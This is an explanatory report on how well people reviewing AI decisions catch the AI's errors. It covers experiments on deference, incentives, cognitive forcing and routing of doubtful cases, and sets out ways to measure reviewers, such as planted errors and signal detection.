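Economists usually assume that advice affects a decision by changing what the decision-maker believes. Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess propose a model in which advice also changes a reviewer's preferences, because she treats the AI's recommendation as the default and departing from it places a burden on her. They call these recommendation-dependent preferences. The burden may be external, such as a higher chance of an audit, or come from the reviewer herself. Almog (2025) explains in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* that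 the recommendation influences the reference point against which she judges the outcome. If she dislikes losses more than she enjoys equivalent gains, a mistake she made by departing from the AI can feel worse than the same mistake made by following it.

Suppose two benefits officers have each read a file and the AI's advice, and both think there is a 60% chance that the claim is valid. The first officer's AI recommended paying the claim, and the second's recommended refusing it. If the officers cared only about being right, and considered both kinds of mistake equally bad, they would both pay. With the penalties from the example above, the first pays but the second refuses, because she would need to be 83% sure that the claim is valid before going against the AI. Since the officers already agree about the claim, giving the second one better information about the AI's reliability would not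 necessarily change her decision.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that reviewers with such preferences follow recommendations too much, and that withholding the AI's recommendation can sometimes improve the final decisions. The reviewer then loses some useful information, but she can act on her own judgement without appearing to overrule the AI. Withholding makes most sense when the AI's prediction is uncertain, because the recommendation is then less useful.

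Almog also cites research by Albright suggesting that an algorithm's recommendation protects judges' reputations when they make visible mistakes. In the model above, that protection lowers A, the penalty for a wrong approval. The jurors raised W, the penalty for a wrong override, when they judged a radiologist more harshly for dismissing an AI's correct warning.

### Being watched using AI

Pressure on reviewers can also make them less willing to follow an AI, if they worry that relying on it makes them look lazy or unskilled. Almog tested this with 220 Americans who sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After each answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time, and could change their answer to match. They earned a $5 bonus if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct.

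Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half were told that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The review did not affect their pay.

| | Ordinary call | Call with a review of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which people switched to the AI's answer | 44.0% | 39.5% |
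| Correct first answers | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Correct final answers | 80.9% | 78.2% |

People who expected a review used the AI less and got more answers wrong. They did not spend significantly longer on the task, and their first answers were no better, so expecting a review didn't make them more careful. Almog estimates that the answers they kept instead of switching were right only about 25% of the time. People who expected a review were also more likely to feel uncomfortable about the call (42 people, compared with 27).

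This is consistent with Lerner and Tetlock. Although participants knew about the review in advance and the researcher had expressed no view on how much AI use was good, they did not expect to explain how they had reached any of their answers. They expected someone to look at a single number, and changing that number was the easiest way to improve their image. An employer that monitors override rates may get the same result. Reviewers may override correct outputs if managers praise independence, or approve wrong ones if managers praise consistency.

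The effect came mainly from participants who were not white, whose use of AI fell by 9.6 points more than that of white participants. This comparison was exploratory and the groups were fairly small, so it needs repeating. The study also used images on which the AI did far better than most people's first guesses. Where people are better than the AI, a reluctance to be seen following it could improve their decisions.

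### What payment for accuracy can do

Both of Almog's groups could earn money for accuracy, and both would have been right more often if they had accepted every recommendation. Payment also did little to help the people who answered questions about films or the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study.

A bonus can persuade a reviewer to check the AI's decisions, but it can't make her better at recognising errors. The reviewer in the earlier calculation who put the AI's error rate at 2% will start checking if a bonus raises the value of catching an error from 100 units to 167. If the cases are so hard that she would catch only 10% of errors instead of 60%, that value has to reach 1,000 units before she will check.

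Paying for overall accuracy is also a poor way to reward checking when errors are rare. Suppose an employer pays 10 cents for each correct final decision, and a reviewer handles 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. If she approves everything without looking, she earns $95. If she catches 60% of the errors and leaves every correct output alone, she earns $98, only $3 more. If she also wrongly changes 4% of the correct outputs, she earns $94.20, which is less than she would have earned by approving everything.

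An employer could instead pay reviewers for each error they catch, but it would have to find out which outputs were wrong and penalise false overrides so that reviewers didn't object to everything.

The research may also understate what good incentives could achieve, because many experiments barely tried them. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, examined 97 papers that used online workers to study human–AI decisions. Of these, 47 described both a fixed payment and a bonus, and most of the rest mentioned no bonus. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts or discussed how payment might have affected their results. Some of the inattention reported in this literature may therefore come from participants who earned the same however they performed. A professional reviewer has more at stake, but if her employer pays her a fixed salary and never checks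 her decisions, her position is fairly similar.

### Can accountability correct a convenient belief?

None of these experiments tested whether accountability stops people from overrating an AI out of self-interest. Hüholt and Szech suggest tracing outcomes back to the person who delegated the decision, but they did not test this, and nobody seems to have published a test of it.

The idea is plausible because tracing removes some of the ambiguity that makes delegation comfortable. A benefits officer who knows she will hear about every successful appeal against her approvals can't so easily assume that the AI gets everything right. But feedback on results doesn't always correct self-serving beliefs, and it didn't for the students with human partners in Coutts, Gerhards and Murad's experiment.

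Tracing could also backfire if people learn about it too late. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who had already taken a position defended it when they were held accountable. Someone who has delegated a decision to an AI and then learns that she must answer for the outcome may insist even more firmly that the AI was competent.

Hüholt and Szech's charity experiment could be adapted to test whether tracing weakens self-serving beliefs. Researchers could tell one group of participants, before they decide, that they will later see which charity received the money and have to explain to another person why they delegated. They could tell a second group only after it had delegated, and tell a third group nothing. If tracing does weaken these beliefs, participants told in advance should rate the AI about the same whether the decision is real or hypothetical. If they delegate less but still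 rate the AI more highly when the decision is real, tracing has changed their behaviour but not their self-serving belief.

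## What the reviewer sees, in what order and under what workload

Accountability and pay can give a reviewer a reason to examine a case, but they don't give her new evidence about it. What she finds depends on three things her employer controls: what is on her screen, whether the AI's answer appears before she has formed her own, and how many other cases are waiting.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

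Cognitive forcing is a step in an interface that makes people think before they accept an AI's advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt doctors who are about to settle on the first plausible diagnosis. People rarely examine each AI recommendation closely. They form a general impression of how good the AI is and rely on that, and an explanation they only glance at may simply improve the impression. If they have to work out their own answer first, they can compare it with the AI's, and a disagreement may make them curious about the reason.

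In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 American online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Those given cognitive forcing had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

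| Results in Buçinca and colleagues | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing raised the share of the AI's errors that people corrected from 8% to 27%. But people without an AI got 49% of the same questions right, so wrong suggestions still made people much less accurate.

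Forcing also made no detectable difference to overall accuracy, probably because people rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions too. The table implies that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and about 67% of the time with forcing. The false override rate therefore rose by about 5 points, while the detection rate rose by 19. The effects of these changes on accuracy nearly cancel out when the AI is wrong a quarter of the time. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and people behaved the same way, forcing would add nearly four errors per hundred cases. This is a rough estimate, and the 5-point rise may be due to chance.

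The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay. All three take time. A 30-second wait on each case would add an hour and 40 minutes to the day of a reviewer with 200 cases. Participants who liked and trusted their version of the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An employer that chooses an interface by asking staff which one they prefer may end up with the one that leads them to miss the most errors.

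Other research also suggests that the order matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI, and incorrect help did more harm when it came before their own judgement. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which even experienced clinicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion first.

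### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results when they tested cognitive forcing on 48 physicians and final-year medical students (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half gave their own answer, then saw the recommendation and could change their mind.

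The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the experiment, it was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. To make the fault more obvious, they also paired the last ten sounds with images from different recordings.

Participants got 81% of the first ten right, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten, so they could be right only by overriding it, and their accuracy fell to 58%. Anyone who realised the AI was always wrong could have got all ten right by choosing the opposite of its recommendation. On these ten, participants who saw the recommendation before answering got 65% right, while those who first answered without it got 52%, about the same as guessing at random.

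Afterwards, only six of the 48 people mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes in the system.

The people who answered first gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they must have abandoned many correct answers after seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. The participants' confidence in their initial answers fell as the AI got worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did.

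Switching to the AI's answer was reasonable for someone who believed the 96% figure. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI really is 96% accurate and the two disagree, the AI has an 89% chance of being right. Answering first shows her that they disagree, but the accuracy figure gives her a good reason to side with the AI.

Frequent disagreement was also the best clue that something was wrong. On the same assumptions, the physician would disagree with a working AI about 27% of the time, and with one that was always wrong 75% of the time. She would notice the change only if she kept count, which is hard when cases arrive one at a time. Software could easily keep count for her and alert the hospital if disagreements suddenly became more common.

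The trial is stronger evidence that cognitive forcing didn't help than that it did harm. The two groups' results diverged significantly over the whole experiment (p = 0.037), but a rough calculation from the published averages for the last ten recordings gives a p-value of about 0.09. The mismatched images may also have confused people, whatever the AI recommended. A real system would rarely fail this quickly or completely.

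The type of evidence may explain why forcing worked better with meals than with heart sounds. Someone who looked back at the picture could see that the AI's list left out an ingredient on the plate. A heart sound is harder to judge, and listening to it again gave the physicians no comparable proof that the AI was wrong.

### Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is

Reviewers take an AI's accuracy into account when they know it. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters followed recommendations more often when they knew that their AI was more accurate. But a single accuracy figure is easy to misread, as the one in the heart-sound trial shows, so a reviewer who knows it may still misjudge how closely to check the AI.

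Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI was 96% accurate overall and correctly identified 97% of abnormal heart sounds and 89% of normal ones. Suppose a reviewer given these figures works in a clinic where 50 of every 1,000 patients have abnormal heart sounds. The AI would flag about 49 of those 50 patients, but also about 105 of the other 950. Only 32% of its warnings would be right, though the reviewer might assume from the figures that about 96% would be. When the AI classified a heart sound as normal, it would be right 99.8% of the time.

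The overall accuracy would also fall to about 89% in this clinic. The AI is more accurate on abnormal heart sounds than on normal ones, and the two rates combine to 96% only if about seven in eight test recordings were abnormal. The reviewer would therefore need to know how well the AI does on patients like hers, and how far to trust each kind of answer.

Telling reviewers how accurate an AI is should leave less room for the self-serving beliefs that Hüholt and Szech describe. Someone who has read that the AI is wrong 20% of the time can't so easily persuade herself that it rarely makes mistakes. But the figure is an average, so she can still tell herself that the case in front of her is easy.

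If an employer truthfully tells the reviewer in the earlier worked example that the AI's error rate is 2%, she will stop checking, and her belief about the AI won't be self-serving. Stating the accuracy can therefore correct her belief without making her check more. A high accuracy figure may even give her a better excuse than ignorance did, because she can quote it to anyone who asks why she didn't look. Experiments have not yet established whether stating the accuracy also weakens the motive to overrate the AI.

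In one version of the meal experiment, participants saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure of its suggestion. They did no better than people who saw only the suggestion and explanation, even though a warning about a particular case should be more useful to a reviewer than an average, since it identifies which decision to check.

Agarwal and colleagues had more success in their fact-checking experiment, where participants saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. People got 72.3% of statements right with these estimates and 68.9% without them. The researchers had first adjusted the estimates against known answers, so that statements rated 70% likely to be true were true about 70% of the time. Confidence figures that nobody has checked this way could easily mislead reviewers.

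### Adjusting a recommendation without new evidence

People may prefer an algorithm even when they know it is no more accurate than a person. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both were typically wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points, and kept the two recommendations within two points of each other.

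For some participants, the recommendation automatically became their prediction. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, although this was not a moral decision and they had no reason to think the algorithm was better. Participants who could adjust the recommendation before submitting it chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often. They also rated their confidence in their predictions higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41 for the first group.

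Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst recommendations, they tended to change them by less. This happened whether the recommendation came from the algorithm or from a person.

Participants had little chance of recognising a bad recommendation. They saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, such as favourite subject and family background, and never found out which predictions were right. They could weigh those facts differently from the model, but had no other information to correct it with.

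Letting staff adjust an AI's output may therefore lead them to use it more but make worse decisions. Sele and Chugunova expect the balance to depend on how reliable the AI is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether she can see and understand the information behind the recommendation.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, a field experiment with a large European savings bank, reports a better result. Giving a human banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not make the advice worse. Customers were also more likely to follow it than advice from the AI alone, particularly when the decision was riskier, and this left them better off. Human involvement can therefore be valuable even if the reviewer corrects few errors, as long as the advice is good and people would otherwise ignore it.

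### Evidence that the AI doesn't have

Reviewers have a better chance of catching errors if they know something the AI doesn't. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong information, such as zeros where a family had a history with the authorities, so some of the scores workers had seen were too high or too low.

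The tool marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject one. Workers still investigated only 66% of the marked cases, and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake.

The workers were better at recognising risk that the tool had underestimated. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations also supported these decisions. After a social worker had visited the family, the county provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

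The workers had heard the call, which the tool had not used. They could also open the county's records, which showed the correct history even when the tool had received zeros. They had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret those records without a score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues believe this access and experience helped, but couldn't test that because they were analysing past decisions. They also point out that the tool didn't explain its scores. If it had displayed the information it used, workers might have noticed the zeros, or might have trusted the display and not opened the records.

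The workers may not have known that any particular score was wrong. Someone who decides mainly based on the call will often depart from a wrong score without noticing the error. That still protects families, but it depends on workers continuing to form their own view of each case. Newer staff who have always had a score may be less able to do so. The results also don't show that workers caught most errors, since they investigated more than half of the cases the tool had marked by mistake.

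Extra information helped in lending too. *The Power of Disagreement*, co-written by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone.

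In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the improvement came from a fairly small number of overrides. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm were most likely to be right when its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Seeing the reasons helped evaluators choose better when to disagree, without making them disagree much more often. Those who disagreed too much made worse decisions. The main benefit was that fewer creditworthy applicants were turned away, without a significant rise in bad loans.

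A related paper by Lu and Zhang, *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company did best when they had both a large amount of information and the algorithm's explanations. It may draw on the same experiment, so it may not be independent support. These results also depend on evaluators reading the explanations, which many of Chan's participants chose not to do.

Reviewers need the energy and motivation to use the information they have. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when they collected and used more soft information, which is hard to reduce to numbers. They added less when they were mentally fatigued or when their interests differed from the lender's.

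Developers could also design an AI to complement what its reviewers already know. Alex Moehring, one of Agarwal's co-authors, told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that people don't account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If a loan officer and an AI both rely on the same payslip, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Moehring suggests training AI to focus on information that people aren't already using, even if the resulting AI isn't the most accurate on its own.

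### Sending people only the doubtful cases

An organisation can also let the AI decide the cases where a reviewer is unlikely to improve on its decision, and send her only the rest. Agarwal and colleagues developed a way to identify those cases by measuring how often people were right at each level of AI confidence and comparing this with how often the AI would be right alone.

In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 people each checked 30 statements based on Wikipedia and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true:

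| AI's estimate that a statement is true | Correct if the AI decides | Correct if a person decides after seeing the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved on the AI when it was unsure and made things worse when it was fairly confident. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and to send everything in between to a person. The researchers then tested this policy and several others on a new group of people:

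| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to either one, though the gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 points. Showing people the AI's estimates for the doubtful cases made no detectable difference, because its estimates contain little useful information when it is unsure. An employer could therefore hide the AI's answers in these cases to prevent reviewers from just following them, with almost no loss in performance.

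The policy also saves time where review is least useful. People spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement. They spent about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it rated it as equally likely to be true or false. Even these shorter reviews of high-confidence cases often led to a worse answer than the AI's.

Routing could make a harmful reviewer useful. The reviewer in the first worked example, who caught 60% of the AI's errors but wrongly changed 4% of its correct outputs, raised the number of errors from 50 to 58 per 1,000 cases. Suppose the AI is confident about 900 of those cases and wrong about 18 of them, and is unsure about the other 100 and wrong about 32. If she reviews only those 100, she corrects about 19 errors and adds about 3, which leaves about 34 in total. Even if she wrongly changed 20% of the correct outputs because these cases are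 harder, there would be about 44 errors, still fewer than the 50 without review.

But nobody reviews the 18 errors in the confident cases. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI decided alone even when it estimated a 30% chance of being wrong, because people did no better. That may be acceptable for facts from Wikipedia, but an agency deciding whether to stop someone's benefits would need to send more cases to people and give them better evidence than a web search. The method also depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. It would have failed on the film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used if the AI's confidence in its wrong answers had been high.

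Routing also has legal consequences, because the cases the AI decides alone may count as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if people carefully review the doubtful ones.

The best division of cases also changes as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This estimate is for members of the public checking facts. A professional with access to evidence that the AI lacks might add more.

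Sending a reviewer 100 cases instead of 1,000 could give her ten times as much time for each. But if her employer responds by laying off nine out of ten reviewers, each one who remains will have as many cases as before, all of them difficult.

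## How to test whether a review is real

Any employer that relies on human review needs to check whether its reviewers catch the AI's errors. The override rate, the share of outputs a reviewer changes, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is of little use on its own.

### Override rates and other records

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. Four reviewers might handle them like this:

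| Reviewer | Overrides | AI errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only wrong outputs | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Overrides at random | 30 | about 1.5 | about 28.5 | about 77 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer from the first worked example | 68 | 30 | 38 | 58 |

The top two reviewers both override 3% of cases, but one leaves 20 errors and the other, who overrides at random, leaves about 77, because a random override changes a correct output 95% of the time. The reviewer from the first worked example leaves more errors than someone who approves everything, even though she overrides more than twice as often as either of the top two and so might seem to be using independent judgement.

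Review times are better evidence that a review was nominal than that it was real. Cigna's doctors can't have read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who knows that her manager checks her times can leave a case open without reading it. The variation in her times is more revealing. If she spends 45 seconds on both a one-page file and a ninety-page one, she probably isn't reading the long one.

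Written reasons show that a reviewer can defend a decision, which is easier than making it well. She can copy the AI's explanation, paste in a standard sentence, or have a language model write reasons specific to the case. Reasons that include a fact missing from the AI's explanation are better evidence of a real review, though a language model with access to the file can write those too.

Software can log which documents a reviewer opened before deciding. If she never opened a payslip that contradicted the AI's output, she didn't check the output against it. But she can click through every page without reading any of them. To find out whether she would notice an error, her employer has to know which outputs are wrong before she reviews them.

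### Planted threats at airports

A seeded error is a known wrong output that an organisation places among real ones to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports have used the same idea for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing software called Threat Image Projection. The software adds pictures of guns and other threats to X-ray images of real bags and records how the screener responds. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a message then tells her whether she found or missed the planted item. She also gets a message if she raises an alarm when nothing was planted.

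The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, who studied how training improves screeners' performance, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airport screeners, like people who review an AI's decisions, look for something rare, though they search the bags themselves. Without planted threats, an airport would have almost no data on how many real ones its staff miss. Planted threats can also show when performance slips. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes. Their hit rate initially dropped by 2%, then fell faster as the shift went on. The EU allows screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*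 notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time.

### Seeding errors among AI decisions

A benefits agency could test its officers in a similar way. It would first need realistic errors, preferably ones its AI has made. Some could come from successful appeals, but those may be easier to spot than most because somebody has already noticed them. To find subtler errors, the agency would need experts to decide a random sample of approved cases again without seeing the AI's answers.

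Asking several AI models to supply the right answers would be cheaper but risky. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight setups of the language model GPT-4o sort 1,199 British parliamentary questions by topic. On 191 of them, all eight chose the same topic, but the human coders chose a different one. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but eight matching answers from one model are not eight independent opinions.

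The agency then has to hide the errors. Each test case needs a plausible name, current dates and an ordinary place in the queue, or officers will learn to recognise it. Airports have a similar problem, because a fake item can be easier or harder to spot depending on how the software blends it into the image. Officers should know that the agency seeds errors, but not which cases contain them. If it adds one error for every 50 cases, an officer who reviews 200 cases a day sees four, which gives the agency 100 results for that officer after 25 working days.

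Errors planted to test reviewers must not hurt anyone. The agency can alter a copy of a closed case, and its software should cancel the officer's decision before a payment is stopped or a letter is sent. The software should also tell her straight away that the case was a test, so that she doesn't spend time investigating an invented claimant. If a company tests programmers by inserting a harmful command among a coding agent's requests, the command must do nothing even if a programmer clicks "allow".

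If an officer corrects a share p of n seeded errors, the 95% margin of error on her detection rate is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An officer who catches 12 of 20 has a detection rate of 60%, but the margin of error is 21 points, so her true rate could be anywhere from 39% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50–70%.

The reviewer could catch every seeded error by objecting to everything, so the agency also has to measure how often she overrides outputs known to be correct. Suppose she wrongly changes 8 of 200 correct outputs, or 4%. Her true rate probably lies between about 1.3% and 6.7%. If the AI's error rate and her detection rate match those in the first worked example, she breaks even at about 3.2%, which falls within that range, so the test can't show whether she helps or harms. Because 4% is so close to 3.2%, the agency would need about 2,000 verified correct outputs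 to find out.

Seeding errors can also make a reviewer more alert to real ones, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. This is a good reason to keep seeding permanently, but it means a short test will probably overstate how many errors she catches the rest of the year.

### Skill and caution

A low detection rate can mean that a reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, or that she needs a lot of evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory's usual measure of skill is

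d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 4% of correct outputs scores 0.25 − (−1.75), or 2.0. A colleague who catches 80% but wrongly changes 12% also scores 2.0, so the two are equally skilled, though the colleague objects more readily.

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the colleague leaves 124 errors per 1,000 cases and the first reviewer leaves 58. The colleague misses 10 fewer errors but spoils 76 more correct outputs, so she would be the better choice if a missed error did more than about eight times as much harm as a wrongly changed output. An employer can change how readily reviewers object by telling them how serious each kind of mistake is, but that won't raise d′.

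To find out why a reviewer didn't correct an error, an employer could use a list from Gaube and colleagues to check whether she had the relevant information, noticed it, interpreted it correctly, and had the authority and a practical way to intervene. Training her to concentrate won't help if she never had access to the payslip, and a better display won't help if she saw the error but had no time to complete the override form.

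### A test for self-serving review

Seeded errors can also show whether a reviewer's mistakes depend on who benefits from them. Suppose a benefits agency pays its officers a bonus based on how much money they save. Its AI reads claimants' payslips to work out their income, and the agency plants a misreading in 120 test claims. In 60, chosen at random, the misreading overstates the claimant's income by £200 a month, which cuts the benefit and raises the officer's bonus. In the other 60, it understates the income by £200 a month, which raises the benefit and lowers the bonus. The officer can find either error by opening the payslip.

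| Seeded errors | Planted | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the officer's bonus | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Lower the officer's bonus | 60 | 42 | 70% |

Her overall detection rate is 50%, which could easily pass for tiredness. But the gap between the two groups is 40 points, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 56:

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/60 + 0.7 × 0.3/60)

Inattention alone would produce no gap if the two sets of errors were equally hard to spot. Random assignment makes the files similar on average, but an income that is too low might still look odder than one that is too high. The agency could check by giving the same claims to officers who receive no bonus. Suppose they catch 33 of the errors that overstate income and 39 of those that understate it, a gap of 10 points. The difference between the two groups' gaps is 30 points, with an interval of about 6 to 54. This interval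 is wider than the one for the first gap because the second group's results are uncertain too.

A gap doesn't show what the officer was thinking, but the agency's logs might help if they record whether she opened each payslip. If she opened payslips equally often in both groups but corrected fewer of the errors in her favour, she probably noticed some and chose not to correct them, like the participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiments. If she opened fewer payslips when the AI's figure suited her, she may have been avoiding bad news, or she may sincerely believe that most claimants understate their income. Removing the bonus for a random half of the officers would show how much of the gap the bonus causes.

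A reviewer who mainly wants to finish early would show no such gap. To detect her, the agency could plant equally visible errors, some that take one click to correct and others that take a two-page form. If she corrects far more of the one-click errors, she is probably noticing some of the others and leaving them alone.

### Comparing the human, the AI and both together

A reviewer may catch many seeded errors and still make worse decisions with the AI than without it. To find out, an organisation has to compare the decisions made by the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI.

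Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and tested it on a trial of a risk-scoring tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether a person who has just been arrested must deposit money (cash bail) or can be released on a promise to return. The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

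The researchers analysed 1,891 first arrests. They knew the tool's recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen half. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of the cases where the judge couldn't see it, and in 24% of the cases where the judge could. This comparison shows that the tool changed some decisions, although the 24% override rate alone might suggest that it had no influence.

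It is harder to measure whether those changes were improvements. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe. A lender has the same problem with rejected applicants, who never get a chance to repay.

Researchers can't observe whether someone given bail would have behaved well without it, but they can estimate whether a tool's recommendations make unnecessary bail less common. If they randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees the recommendation, the share of people who would behave well if released without bail should be about the same in both groups. Each of these people is either released without bail or given bail unnecessarily. Suppose 57% of all cases end in release without bail and good behaviour when the judge decides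 alone, and 60% do with the tool. Unnecessary bail must then be about 3 percentage points less common with the tool, even though nobody knows how common it is in either group. Researchers can directly count the opposite mistake, releasing someone without bail who then misbehaves.

In one study, showing the judge a tool's recommendation did not significantly improve accuracy. There was also no clear evidence that the judge's overrides corrected the tool's mistakes.

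The tool never decided alone in the trial, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have achieved in the cases where they couldn't know the outcome. Even with this uncertainty, the tool would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. So would Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same information. Whether the judge is preferable still depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against wrongful release. When the aim was to predict missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, but the tool was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

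These were interim results from one county, and "accurate" referred only to whether people would misbehave if released without cash bail. A judge may have other legitimate aims. The method is still useful to organisations that can't legally let an AI decide alone, because they can compare the AI with their reviewers without letting it make the decisions.

### Why one test isn't enough

People change as they get used to an AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this. They split the overall effect of an AI into the immediate effect of first getting it and the habituation effect, which is the further change after repeated use. They also define a skilling effect, which is the difference between someone who loses the AI after using it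 and someone who never had it.

Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of patients correctly without an AI and 80% when they first get one. After a year of daily use, they diagnose 74% correctly with it and only 66% if the hospital takes it away. The immediate effect is +10 points, the habituation effect is −6, and the overall effect is +4. The skilling effect is −4, since the doctors have become worse at working alone. A one-week trial would miss most of the habituation and skilling effects.

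Randomly switching the AI on and off for each patient, as the Dane County trial did for each arrest, can also give the wrong answer, because using the AI for some patients still affects doctors' decisions about the others. If using it half the time produced half of each change, the hospital would record 77% accuracy with the AI and 68% without it, and conclude that the AI adds 9 points when a year of full use adds 4. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial by Imai and colleagues found no sign that one case affected the next, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak.

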